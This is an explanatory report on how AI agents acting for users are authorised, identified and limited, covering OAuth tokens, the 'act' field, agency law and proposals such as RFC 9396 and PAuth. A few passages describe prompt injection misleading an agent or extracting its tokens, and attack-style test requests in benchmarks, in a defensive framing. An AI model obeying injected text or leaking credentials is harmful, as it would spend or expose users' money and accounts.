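# Authorisation, delegation and liability for AI agents acting across many services

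## Tokens, authority and the parties involved

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions in other computer systems to carry out a task for someone. Unlike a chatbot that only suggests a hotel, an agent can open a travel site, choose a room and pay for it. To do this, it needs access to the accounts of its user, the person or organisation it acts for, and the companies that run those accounts need a way to decide which of its requests to accept. They usually use a token, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof that its holder may do certain things. Engineers designed tokens for ordinary apps years before agents began making purchases. The law on who is bound by a purchase is much older and developed around human intermediaries.

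### A hotel booking

Suppose Ana asks an agent to book her a hotel room for at most $300. She lets it use her calendar to find the dates, a travel site to book the room and her debit card to pay. She does not mention refunds. The agent hands the search to a second agent, and the task ends in a non-refundable booking for $340.

The source of the extra $40 is unknown. The first agent may have left the limit out of its message to the second, the second may have returned a price before tax, or the site may have raised the price on the last page. Even this small purchase involves seven kinds of party, and each has different information.

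| Party | Part in the booking | Information it normally has |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ana, who gives the instruction | Her own words, any consent screens, the agent's report and later her bank statement |
| Agent provider | The company that supplies or runs an agent | The instruction and, if the company keeps them, logs of the agent's steps |
| Agent | The AI system that acts for Ana; a second one does the search | Whatever text Ana, the services and the other agent supply |
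| Authorization server | The system that asks for Ana's consent and issues tokens | The account, the application and the permissions, but not the instruction |
| Service | The calendar and the travel site | The login or token, and each request |
| Bank | The issuer of the debit card | The merchant, the amount and the card details, but as a rule not the booking terms |
| Third party | Someone who gave the agent no authority, such as a colleague whose name appears in Ana's calendar | Usually nothing, until the effects arrive |

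One company can hold several of these positions at once. For example, it might supply the agent, run the calendar and operate the authorization server that controls access to the calendar. Ana's $300 limit exists only in her conversation with the first agent. The travel site and the bank learn of it only if someone passes it on in a form their systems can read.

### From passwords to tokens

Authentication confirms who is making a request, and authorisation settles what that person or program may do. A bank card's PIN authenticates the holder, while the daily withdrawal limit restricts how much the holder is authorised to take out. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds auditability, which lets everyone concerned check afterwards that nobody has altered the credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper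 for the standards body OpenID Foundation, explains that when an agent is involved, someone has to authenticate both its software and the user, and record that the user meant to hand over particular permissions.

Before tokens, an app that needed access to a person's account commonly asked for the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that replaced this practice, lists its problems. The app had to store the password, typically in readable form. It got far more access than it needed, and the user could not limit how long that access lasted. Revoking one app's access meant changing the password, which cut off all the others, and a break-in at any of them exposed everything the password protected.

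OAuth lets a user give an application limited access to an account on another service without sharing the password. In Hardt's example, a printing company needs photographs from a photo-sharing site. The user signs in at an authorization server that the photo site trusts and approves the printer's request. The authorization server then gives the printer an access token, which the photo site checks before releasing the pictures. The token permits only a named set of actions, called a scope, for a limited time. In OAuth's vocabulary, the user is the "resource owner", the photo site is the "resource server" and the printer is the "client", which is the role an AI agent takes.

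This works well for Ana's calendar. She approves a scope that covers reading events, and if the agent tries to delete one, the calendar service rejects the request. The travel site may offer the same kind of connection, or it may have only web pages made for people. In that case, the agent may open a browser and click through the pages under Ana's login. South warns that agents working this way bypass the controls that services have built around tokens.

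Ana could paste the card number into her instructions and ask the agent to stay within budget, but the limit would then depend entirely on the agent's reliability. South and colleagues would rather have a booking service store the card and enforce an explicit spending limit.

### Acting for the user, or as the user

Once Ana consents, the program may appear to the service either as Ana or as itself, acting for her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), a companion standard, calls the first impersonation and the second delegation. Under impersonation, a program receives a user's rights within a defined setting and is "indistinguishable" from the user there. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that it is acting as the user's representative. A token can show this by naming both the user and the program.

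Impersonation in this technical sense is not fraud. The user may have agreed to it, and the token may still limit the agent to certain actions, a set period or a single use. But if the agent books under Ana's login, the travel site logs the booking under her name, and someone reading the log later may be unable to tell her clicks from the agent's. With delegation, the log entry can name both Ana and the agent.

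The less informative arrangement has been more common in practice. South found in 2025 that agents' actions often could not be distinguished from their users' actions. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secrets that several programs use. A shared key can hide which user was involved as well as which agent acted. These figures describe workplaces, though, and are weak evidence about consumers like Ana. South describes the OAuth consent screen as the main way for agents to connect to a consumer's e-mail or financial accounts.

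### Authority in law

Lawyers used the word "agent" long before software engineers did. In the common law, agency is the relationship that arises when two persons, a principal and an agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. This definition comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of American law. DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting, notes in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (2006) that the basic doctrines are similar across common-law countries.

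An agent has actual authority when, at the moment of acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done, based on what the principal has said or done towards the agent. The test leaves room for discretion. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) describe a manager who hands an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for a courier, although others charge $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to spend that much, because the manager stressed the urgency and said nothing about cost. If the manager had set a $100 limit, it would have been hard to defend a belief that the manager wanted the assistant to pay $150. Human agents are also legally expected to read instructions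 sensibly and, in some circumstances, to check with the principal.

Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a principal, based on something the principal said or did. The supposed agent's own assurances are not enough. DeMott illustrates this limit with *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006). A man with an e-mail address at Recovery Express's domain ordered used railcars from CSX and paid with a cheque for about $115,000, which bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express and lost. The court reasoned that an e-mail address shows some connection with a company but does not prove authority to act for it, because otherwise even the night watchman could sign contracts for the firm.

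An older case that DeMott recounts, *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), had the opposite outcome. Edison's company sent a man to hire singers for promotional recitals, on the private understanding that their pay would depend on each recital's revenue. He hired them on the ordinary terms of the trade, with no such condition. The contracts bound the company because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction.

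If Ana had sent a human assistant, actual authority would depend on what she told the assistant, including the $300 limit. Apparent authority would depend on what she did that the travel site could observe, so a limit she mentioned only in private might not bind the site.

But her agent is software, which the law ordinarily treats as a tool. A program cannot hold rights or owe obligations, so in DeMott's account it cannot be an agent in the legal sense. It is its user's instrument, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, even in a way nobody foresaw, the user's position under agency law is the same as with any other faulty equipment. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who was on a "frolic", but DeMott rejects that comparison for programs. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, uses the term "electronic agents",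 but its official commentary describes them as machines and tools.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds an apparent consensus behind the tool view but points out that the *Restatement* limits it with the words "at present". Some of the scholars he cites would extend agency law to software that exercises discretion, because agency law exists to manage discretion. Others object that a principal is not liable for acts outside the agent's actual and apparent authority, so treating an AI system as a legal agent could release its user from liability in the very cases where the system had strayed furthest, and the system has no money of its own. This objection seems the weightier one for anyone who suffers a loss. Desai and Riedl avoid the choice by using agency law as a list of harms that engineers should design against.

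[Correction: that last sentence is garbled. It should read: "For anyone who suffers a loss, the objection about straying agents is the weightier one."]

The tool view also has a weakness, because it assigns the consequences to whoever uses the tool. The user of a fax machine is easy to identify, but Ana instructs her agent while a company runs it, so either could count as the user. The best-known decision does not help much here, because one company both ran the software and spoke through it. South and colleagues recount that Air Canada denied liability for wrong information from its website's chatbot, and lost because the chatbot was part of the airline's own digital infrastructure.

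### Permitted, wanted, answered for

Calling a booking "authorised" can mean that the system permitted it, that the user wanted it, or that a particular person must answer for it. If Ana's token passes every check at the travel site, that shows only that the system permitted the booking.

Technical permission is the easiest to establish, since the service can compare the request with the token, but it is narrow. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a valid scope to issue refunds up to a certain sum. Any refund within that limit passes, even if it needed a manager's approval or the company had suspended refunds at the time.

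The user's intent is harder to establish. A person who clicks "Book" beneath a price leaves fairly clear evidence of intent, but an agent has to interpret loose instructions. "Handle my travel", an example in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), sets no spending limit and leaves open whether a non-refundable purchase is acceptable. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that a signed token proves that the holder of a key delegated authority, but not that a human intended the particular action that followed. The problem is worse in a chain of agents, where the human approved only the general goal.

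*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) goes further, arguing that a system can estimate a user's intent before an action but can never confirm it, even afterwards, because nobody can observe the user's state of mind. This applies to Ana's wishes about refunds, which she never expressed. Her $300 limit, however, is something a program can compare with a price, and the paper lists staying under budget among the rules that a checkpoint can test. Somebody still has to turn her sentence into such a rule and place it at a point the booking request must pass through.

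Liability for the booking depends on law and contract, and need not follow from permission or intent. Edison's company never wanted singers on unconditional terms, but the bargain still bound it. In Ana's case, those who might be liable include Ana, the provider of either agent, the travel site, the hotel and the bank. The rules for disputed debit card payments are separate from the rules on whether she has a contract with the hotel. The size of the loss is also open to argument. It is $40 if she would have taken the room at $300, and perhaps the full $340 if she has no use for a room she cannot cancel.

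## Issuing a token that names both user and agent

The travel site can record that an agent booked a room for Ana only if the token it receives identifies both of them. Ordinary OAuth tokens are issued with Ana's consent and usually identify the application that asked for access, but one application may run many agents, so the token may not show which agent made the booking. The token exchange standard has a field for the agent, and newer proposals would also show Ana the agent's name before she consents.

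### From request to booking

Suppose the travel site accepts requests from programs and runs its own authorization server, and Ana uses her agent through an assistant app. The app would normally get a token through OAuth's authorization-code flow. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, specifies this flow for agents. For Ana's booking, the flow works as follows.

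1. The app asks the booking system for rooms without a token. The system refuses, and its reply shows where to find the authorization server and usually which scope the request needs.
2. The app identifies itself to the authorization server. It may have registered beforehand, or it can point to a public file that describes it.
3. The app generates a random secret and keeps it. It opens Ana's browser at the authorization server and sends along a hash of the secret (a short fingerprint computed from it), the scope it wants and the service where it will use the token.
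4. Ana signs in. A consent screen shows her which app is asking and what it wants to do, and she approves.
5. The authorization server sends her browser back to the app with a short-lived code.
6. The app sends the code and the original secret straight to the authorization server. The server hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash it received earlier. If they match, it issues an access token.
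7. The app repeats its request with the token attached. The booking system checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the action, and then returns the rooms.

The authorization server sends a code before the token because its reply passes through Ana's browser, where other software might intercept it. The token goes directly to the app. The comparison of hashes, known as PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), makes an intercepted code useless. The app first sends SHA-256(*v*), the hash of a secret *v*, and reveals *v* only when it collects the token. SHA-256 is practically impossible to reverse, so a thief who has seen both the hash and the code still lacks *v*. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), this ensures that only the program that started the flow can exchange the code for a token. PKCE does not establish which of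 the app's agents will use the token afterwards.

### Reading the token

To the app, an access token can be a meaningless string. Many authorization servers use a signed format called a JSON Web Token, which the service can decode and check for itself. A token for Ana's booking might look like this once decoded:

```json
{
  "iss": "travel-site-login",
  "aud": "travel-site-bookings",
  "sub": "ana-4821",
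  "client_id": "assistant-app",
  "scope": "rooms:search rooms:book",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent-07"
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| "iss" (issuer) | The authorization server that issued the token |
| "aud" (audience) | The service that should accept it; any other service should refuse it |
| "sub" (subject) | The user whose authority the agent is using, here Ana |
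| "client_id" | The registered application that requested the token |
| "scope" | The permitted actions, here searching for rooms and booking them |
| "exp" (expiry) | The moment the token stops working, in seconds since the start of 1970; here noon UTC on 5 December 2026 |
| "act" (actor) | The party acting for the user; the "sub" inside it identifies the agent |

The outer "sub" field identifies the person whose rights are in use, and the "sub" field inside "act" identifies whoever is using them. In the standard by Jones and colleagues, "act" holds only identity information, so an expiry time placed inside it would have no meaning. When deciding whether to allow a request, a service must consider the outer fields together with the current actor. The travel site could therefore let Ana cancel any booking but refuse the same request when "act" shows that an agent is making it. One "act" field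 can also contain another, to record a chain of agents.

If the authorization server leaves out "act", the token still works, but it identifies only Ana and the assistant app to the site. Many systems then infer the agent from "client_id", according to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposed extension (McGuinness, 2026). This inference is sound when one application runs one agent, but it fails when several agents share a registration, or when a request passes through intermediaries or into another organisation. For example, Ana's assistant app might use the same "client_id" for its calendar, shopping and booking agents.

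The "act" field doesn't show whether the actor is an AI system, either. In Jones and colleagues' example, the actor is an administrator working on a user's behalf. McGuinness proposes adding a field called "sub_profile" to classify the actor, so that a service could apply different rules to AI agents and human staff.

The token doesn't include Ana's $300 limit because an ordinary scope specifies actions but not amounts. Including the limit requires a more structured kind of permission.

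### Adding the agent by token exchange

The authorization-code flow does not by itself produce an "act" field. Under the token exchange standard, a program sends the authorization server a "subject token" for the user and can add an "actor token" for the party that will act. The server validates both and may issue a new token that names both parties.

Jones and colleagues give worked examples of impersonation and delegation. In the impersonation example, a program submits only a user's token and receives a new one, valid for an hour at another service, that identifies only the user. Delegation also requires an actor token, which in the second example is an administrator's. The resulting token names the user in "sub" and the administrator in "act". The user's original token also has a "may_act" field identifying the administrator as someone allowed to act for the user, which the authorization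 server can check before issuing the new token.

Even when a request supplies both tokens, the standard lets the authorization server's policy decide whether the issued token names both the user and the agent. The standard also doesn't specify how the program obtained Ana's token. She may have approved the assistant app weeks earlier without seeing the booking agent's name.

### Separate proof of user, agent and delegation

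South and colleagues propose giving the service separate evidence about the user, the agent and the relationship between them. Their framework builds on OpenID Connect, which extends OAuth to handle sign-in. In OpenID Connect, a company called the OpenID Provider confirms who the user is, often through a "sign in with" button on other sites.

The user's ID token is the one people already use for everyday logins. The OpenID Provider signs it to prove that it has authenticated Ana. The agent's ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits. Ana registers the agent with the provider, or the agent's vendor does so automatically, so that services can look it up. South and colleagues say that the agent's owner controls its keys, but they don't say who signs this token. The delegation token connects the two identities. Ana signs it herself, and it contains references to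 both ID tokens, such as their hashes, so nobody can attach it to a different agent unnoticed. It can also include an expiry time, the limits she set and a summary of the task.

An example in the paper shows why a service might want a description of the agent. A physician uses a text-only agent in a telemedicine portal, and the agent signs in with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a fully capable physician and gives it a patient's entire record, including a video assessment that the agent cannot process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the credentials had disclosed that the agent could process only text, the portal could have asked a human to review the video.

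The user's signature is the largest departure from ordinary OAuth. When an authorization server signs a token, anyone relying on it has to trust the server's claim that Ana consented. Her own signature would be more direct evidence, but she would need a signing key and software to manage it. Most consumers do not knowingly have either, and the software could misdescribe what she was signing.

South and colleagues consider an alternative based on verifiable credentials, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for signed statements that the holder can show to anyone. Ana could disclose only the facts a service needs, without involving a central provider each time. OpenID Connect, however, has better-tested software for renewing and withdrawing tokens and for restricting where they work. South and colleagues expect that a mixture will often be most practical, such as an agent's ID token containing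 a verifiable credential.

All these arrangements depend on the agent having a reliable identity. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, distinguishes the agent's identifier from its credential. The identifier is a unique name, which anyone could copy into a message. The credential ties that name to a cryptographic key that the agent's software controls. Before issuing a credential, a provisioning system checks evidence about the software, such as where it is running and whether anyone has altered it. Credentials should be short-lived, so the system repeats the process at each renewal. An agent could present this credential when an authorization server asks for an actor token.

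### Choosing how the agent connects

The agent could use Ana's own session, the signed-in state that her browser keeps after she logs in. This needs no cooperation from the travel site, and for a small hotel that has only a booking form, it may be the only option. But the agent can then do almost anything Ana can on the site, including reading her past trips and cancelling future ones.

A shared service account belongs to a program instead of a person. It suits work that no user requested, such as a nightly check of room prices, and it keeps working when employees leave. Programs often log in to such an account with a static API key, which Kasselman and colleagues call an "antipattern" for agent identity. Anyone with a copy of the key can use it, and the key doesn't identify who is using it. It also usually stays in use for a long time because replacing it is awkward.

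Token exchange, a published standard since 2020, can preserve both the user's and the agent's identities. It works without the user present, provided that the program already holds a token for that user. Its weakness is that it has no built-in way to ask the user to consent to a particular agent, as Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025) point out in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*. They also describe it as designed mainly for communication between servers or for impersonation, which seems unfair because the standard defines delegation and gives a full example of it.

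The draft's own proposal adds the agent to the authorization-code flow. When the app sends Ana to the authorization server, it identifies the booking agent in a "requested_actor" parameter. The consent screen should then show the app, the agent and the scopes. If Ana approves, the server ties the code to her, the app and the agent. To collect the token, the app must supply the code, the PKCE secret and an actor token from the agent, and the server checks that the actor token belongs to the agent Ana approved. The resulting token must contain an "act" field. This closes most of the gap between what Ana agreed to and what the token records, although the draft makes the consent screen optional.

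None of the extensions is a finished standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, accepts drafts from anyone, and each draft lapses after six months unless its authors renew or replace it. Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft expired in February 2026. McGuinness published his in April as an individual submission. In July, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), by Xue of Alibaba and others, proposed combining several OAuth extensions, including one that keeps evidence of the user's consent. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has got further, because an IETF working group adopted it and replaced it with its own document.

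As of December 2026, a service can use published standards to issue a token that names both Ana and the agent. It obtains Ana's consent through the authorization-code flow, then uses token exchange to add the agent. For purchases, this seems better than a borrowed session or a shared account, but the service would have to put the agent's name on the consent screen on its own initiative.

### When someone steals the token

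Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns that attackers who find tokens in an app's storage or a server's logs can send requests that look legitimate. An "act" field does not prevent this, because the thief's requests would carry the agent's name and appear in the log as the agent's.

A key-bound token also requires proof that the sender controls a particular cryptographic key. The agent's software creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the authorization server the public one. The server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token's "cnf" field. With each request, the software uses the private key to sign a short statement that identifies the request, and the service checks the signature against the key identified in the token. Someone who steals only the token cannot produce the signature.

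DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) is an OAuth standard that works this way. Mutual TLS is an alternative in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates when they open it. Kasselman and colleagues point out that many large systems route traffic through proxies or load balancers, which end one connection and start another, so the proof does not reach the final service. Signatures on individual requests do reach it. However, an attacker who captures a signed request might send it again, so signed requests also need short lifetimes, and services need a way to recognise repeats.

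Key-bound tokens require more work from both the app and the service, and someone has to store the private key safely. A short-lived bearer token may be enough for reading Ana's calendar. The extra protection is easier to justify for a token that can spend her money.

Binding the token to a key does not help if a malicious web page misleads the agent, because the agent's own software will then sign the harmful request. Kasselman and colleagues address a related danger, that a prompt injection (text the model mistakes for an instruction) could make the language model reveal the token. They require that the model never have access to credentials. In such a design, the surrounding software attaches the token after the model has chosen an action, so the model has no token to reveal.

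### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so its rules affect what those services receive. Anthropic donated the protocol to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in 2025. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, but automated systems download the same kits repeatedly, so this figure is a poor guide to the number of users. Anthropic's directory for Claude models lists over 950 MCP servers, the connection points that services offer to agents.

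The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, makes authorisation optional, but web-based servers that offer it should follow the specification's rules. Programs on the user's own computer usually take their credentials from the local environment instead.

Under those rules, authorization servers must implement OAuth 2.1, a draft that updates OAuth 2.0. The app must use PKCE and must stop if the authorization server does not advertise support for it. It must also specify which MCP server the token is for, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other recipient. If the travel site's MCP server needs data from an airline, it must obtain a separate token and may not pass on the one it received from Ana's app.

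The July version also has a defence against mix-up attacks, in which a malicious authorization server tries to obtain a code that an honest one issued. The app must record which server it sent the user to. If the reply identifies its issuer, the app must check that the two match before handing over the code, and stop if they don't. Authorization servers should identify themselves in their replies but do not yet have to.

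The specification uses bearer tokens, and its list of underlying standards includes neither token exchange nor DPoP. A service can therefore meet every requirement with a token that has no "act" field and works for anyone who steals it.

The protocol's maintainers acknowledge the gap in an August roadmap post, which describes MCP authorisation as built around a person approving access in a browser, while more and more requests come from agents whose users are absent (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The November update adds that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens, which an app uses to obtain new access tokens without asking the user again (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A working group on agent identity is forming to finalise the use of DPoP and work on token exchange. The next release is due on 30 March 2027, but the maintainers do not promise in the roadmap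 to include either.

Employers can also use Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension that the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog lists as stable. The organisation approves a connection centrally, and its employees get access at their first login without having to approve each application. This saves effort and gives the organisation control over which services its agents can reach, but an employee may never see a consent screen for a connection that operates in their name.

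### The booking in the log

Suppose the travel site's log has columns for the user, the application and the agent. The same $340 booking would produce different entries depending on how the agent connected:

| Connection | User | Application | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's own session | Ana | Web browser | Blank |
| Shared service account | Blank | Assistant app | Blank |
| Token without "act" | Ana | Assistant app | Blank |
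| Token with "act" | Ana | Assistant app | booking-agent-07 |

If the agent used Ana's session and she complains about the price, the site's staff could reasonably conclude that she chose the room herself. Likewise, a workplace auditor might conclude that an employee deleted files when an agent did. With a shared account, nobody is wrongly blamed, but the site's staff have to ask the agent provider which customer was involved.

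A token without "act" shows that an application took part, but not whether Ana pressed a button in the app or an agent made the booking while she was asleep. A token with "act" shows which happened, provided the site copies the field into its log. If the site saves only "sub", its log will name only Ana.

The agent's identifier also has to be specific. If the provider gives every customer's booking agent the same name, the log distinguishes Ana from the software, but only the provider's records can show which run of the agent made the booking and what instructions it had.

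## Limiting what the agent may do

A token that names both Ana and her booking agent can still permit far more than she asked for. The scope "rooms:book" covers both a $90 hostel bed and a $3,000 suite. Engineers have proposed several ways to add the missing details, but the agent still decides whatever those details leave open.

### What a scope leaves out

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers, so the user must either approve transfers of any amount to anyone or abandon the task.

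A service could define narrower scopes, such as one for bookings under $300, but it would need a great many. With ten price bands, two refund policies and 365 arrival dates, the travel site would need 7,300 scopes (10 × 2 × 365), before counting hotels or lengths of stay. Some limits also depend on information that nobody has when the user gives consent. If the task is to transfer a quarter of a bank balance, the amount is unknown until the agent looks up the balance.

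### Structured requests

In 2023, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell published an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, better known by its number, RFC 9396. An app can use it to send a list of structured objects, called "authorization_details", instead of a scope or alongside one. Each object has a type, which determines what other fields it may contain. The authorization server can show these details on the consent screen and copy the approved ones into the token. For Ana's booking, they might look like this:

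```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "hotel_booking",
      "locations": ["travel-site-bookings"],
      "actions": ["search", "book"],
      "check_in": "2026-12-11",
      "check_out": "2026-12-12",
      "max_total": { "amount": "300.00", "currency": "USD" },
      "total_includes": ["taxes", "mandatory_fees"],
      "max_bookings": 1,
      "refundable_only": true
    }
  ]
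}
```

The standard defines "type", "locations" and "actions". The travel site would have to define the other fields, and a rival site might use different names or have no field for a price limit. The authorization server must reject a type it doesn't recognise, so the app can't invent a limit and rely on the site to enforce it.

Writing the limit out this way raises questions that "at most $300" leaves open. Without "total_includes", a room at $295 before tax might pass and then cost $340. The "max_bookings" field is meant to stop the agent booking two rooms at $300 each, but it works only if the site keeps count of bookings, because the token doesn't change when the agent uses it. The dates come from Ana's calendar, so the app has to read the calendar before it can request this permission. Ana never mentioned refunds, so the value of "refundable_only" is either the app's guess or her answer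 to a follow-up question.

With these fields in the token, the travel site could refuse the $340 booking even if the agent failed to apply the limit. But the site would also learn how much Ana is willing to pay, which a seller could use when deciding which rooms to show her. A payment mandate, a signed record of what a user allowed an agent to buy or pay, can put a similar limit on the payment itself.

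Sharma and colleagues object that structured requests need concrete values at consent, so a task with several steps requires a separate approval for each one. The objection is fair when the task is to transfer a quarter of a balance, but weaker for Ana, who gave a ceiling, because the travel site can define a field for a ceiling. A ceiling is still a poor substitute for an exact instruction. Sharma and colleagues point out that a $500 spending cap doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when the user said $100.

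### A policy and a sentence to approve

*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), an IETF draft, replaces the fixed fields with a small program. In its example, a user asks an agent to add "something cheap" to a shopping cart on the night of 11 November. The agent interprets this and proposes a policy, written in the access-rule language Rego, that allows a request if the transaction amount is at most $50. The agent signs the proposal and sends it directly to the authorization server, which checks the identities of the user and the agent.

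The server then shows the user a sentence offering to add items under $50 to the cart during the 11 November promotion, until 23:59. If the user approves, the server registers the policy and issues a token that refers to it, and the shop applies the policy to the agent's requests. The token also contains the sentence the user saw, the time of the click and the server's signature over this record, which could matter in a later dispute. An audit trail can record that the software interpreted "cheap" as under $50.

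In the draft's own example, the sentence the user approves doesn't quite match the policy the shop enforces. The sentence covers items under $50, while the policy also accepts exactly $50. The sentence is about adding items to a cart, but the policy checks only the amount, so it would accept any kind of request within the limit. It keeps no running total, so ten items at $50 would each pass. The draft also gives midnight to 6 a.m. as a possible definition of "night", although the permission in the approved sentence runs until 23:59. These are small errors in an illustration, and a finished system could restrict the token in other ways, but a user couldn't notice them from the consent screen. This version of the draft expired on 17 September 2026.

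### Using the task as the permission

Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization), a system in which the task determines what the agent may do. In their main example, a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account, but only if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the task, and software sends it to both banks with a list of the tools available to the agent.
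2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Nobody runs this program.
3. Conventional software, with no language model involved, works out from the program what each request to that bank should look like. The paper calls the result a natural-language slice. Chase's slice is a transfer from the user's account to the Citi card, for the Citi balance divided by four, if that balance exceeds $1,000.
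4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns an "envelope" containing the value, $1,200, a description of how it was obtained and Citi's signature.
5. The agent requests the transfer and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that 1,200 > 1,000 and calculates 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300. It accepts a transfer of $300 to the Citi card. If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user about that particular transfer.

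The agent can't alter the balance because it doesn't have Citi's signing key. The design still relies on Citi to report its own data truthfully.

To test PAuth, the researchers built AuthBench, a benchmark of 100 tasks in banking, messaging, office work, travel and shopping. They took most of the material from AgentDojo, an existing framework for testing agent security, and added the shopping tasks themselves. After replaying a correct run of a task, they sent requests, 634 in all, that changed an amount or a recipient, used a tool the task didn't need or skipped a condition. They ran the tests in AgentDojo and again on OpenClaw, an agent program that people can host themselves, with a separate server for each group of tasks.

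PAuth blocked all 634 requests on both platforms by referring them to the user. It let all 100 tasks through without asking when their descriptions were complete, and 71 with the original descriptions. The other 29 descriptions omitted details or required the agent to look them up elsewhere, for example in a file, so PAuth asked the user. The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the language model, and the operator of each participating server has to pay for its own.

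The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because once a server has the right program, exact matching will reject any request that departs from it, as all 634 did. It is less certain that the translation will produce the right program. GPT-4.1 translated correctly, as did three other models on parts of the benchmark, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were favourable, with mostly unambiguous descriptions and all the necessary tools available. The 29 exceptions are also a poor estimate of how often people give vague instructions, because AgentDojo deliberately includes indirect instructions to create openings for attacks.

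One of the shopping tasks resembles Ana's. The user doesn't want to spend more than $80 and asks for the cheapest item under that price. The shop signs its product list and the cart total, and the bank pays only if the item passed the price check and the payment equals the cart total. But in the checks the paper describes, the software compares the $80 with the item's price, not the cart total. If the shop added $10 for delivery to a $75 item, the bank would apparently accept a payment of $85. In the same way, a tax added on the last page could raise the price of Ana's booking to $340, despite her $300 limit.

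PAuth also requires more from services than the other methods do. Each service has to run a language model and read the full text of the task, so the travel site would learn Ana's budget and anything else she mentioned, such as the reason for her trip. For services that don't adopt PAuth, an organisation could run an intermediary that holds the OAuth tokens and checks each request before forwarding it, but security would then depend on that intermediary.

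### From plain language to a rule

The three methods give the job of translating Ana's words to different parties:

| Method | Who writes the rule | What Ana approves | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 9396 | The assistant app, using fields that the travel site defined | A consent screen based on those fields | The travel site |
| Agent Operation Authorization | The agent | A sentence describing the agent's proposal | The travel site, using the registered policy |
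| PAuth | A language model at each service | The text of her own task | Each service |

When the agent writes the rule, anything that misled the agent can also distort the rule, and the consent screen may be Ana's only chance to notice the error. With PAuth, the agent doesn't write the rule, but Ana approves her own words without seeing how the travel site interpreted them.

Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors will rarely do harm. PAuth refuses anything that no rule permits, so a faulty rule will usually block a legitimate request and cause an extra question. To let a wrong payment through, the faulty rule would have to contain the same wrong account number or amount as the agent's request, which is very unlikely by chance. The argument is convincing for account numbers but weaker for ambiguous phrases, because two language models can misread a phrase the same way. If Ana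 were staying two nights, "at most $300" could mean $300 in total or $300 a night. If the agent and the travel site's model both assumed $300 a night, a $560 booking would pass every check.

Other instructions have no exact meaning. If Ana asks for a hotel near the station, the agent could turn this into "within 800 metres", which a program can test once it is set to use the right station and to measure either along the streets or in a straight line. But the rule could still admit a hotel on the far side of the tracks, 25 minutes away on foot, and exclude one 850 metres down a direct road.

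In Liu and colleagues' method, the agent would choose a figure like this and Ana would see it on the consent screen. PAuth treats anything that a language model must work out during the task as a placeholder that no real value can match, so the service asks Ana about the hotel the agent has chosen. The agent can avoid this interruption by choosing a hotel first and rewriting the task to include its name, which is highlighted for Ana to confirm before she signs. Sharma and colleagues treat other ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that the agent repeat its understanding of the task to the user, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary.

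For a booking like Ana's, it seems sensible to set strict limits on the price, dates and number of rooms, and leave "near the station" to the agent's judgement. If the agent misjudges "near", she has a longer walk, and she can catch the mistake if the confirmation shows the hotel on a map.

### When to ask the user

Asking Ana to confirm every step avoids some of this translation, because she can judge the actual request. *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which helps merchants contest chargebacks, reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with biometric approval, such as a face scan, for each payment. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and pre-approved purchases but has given no date.

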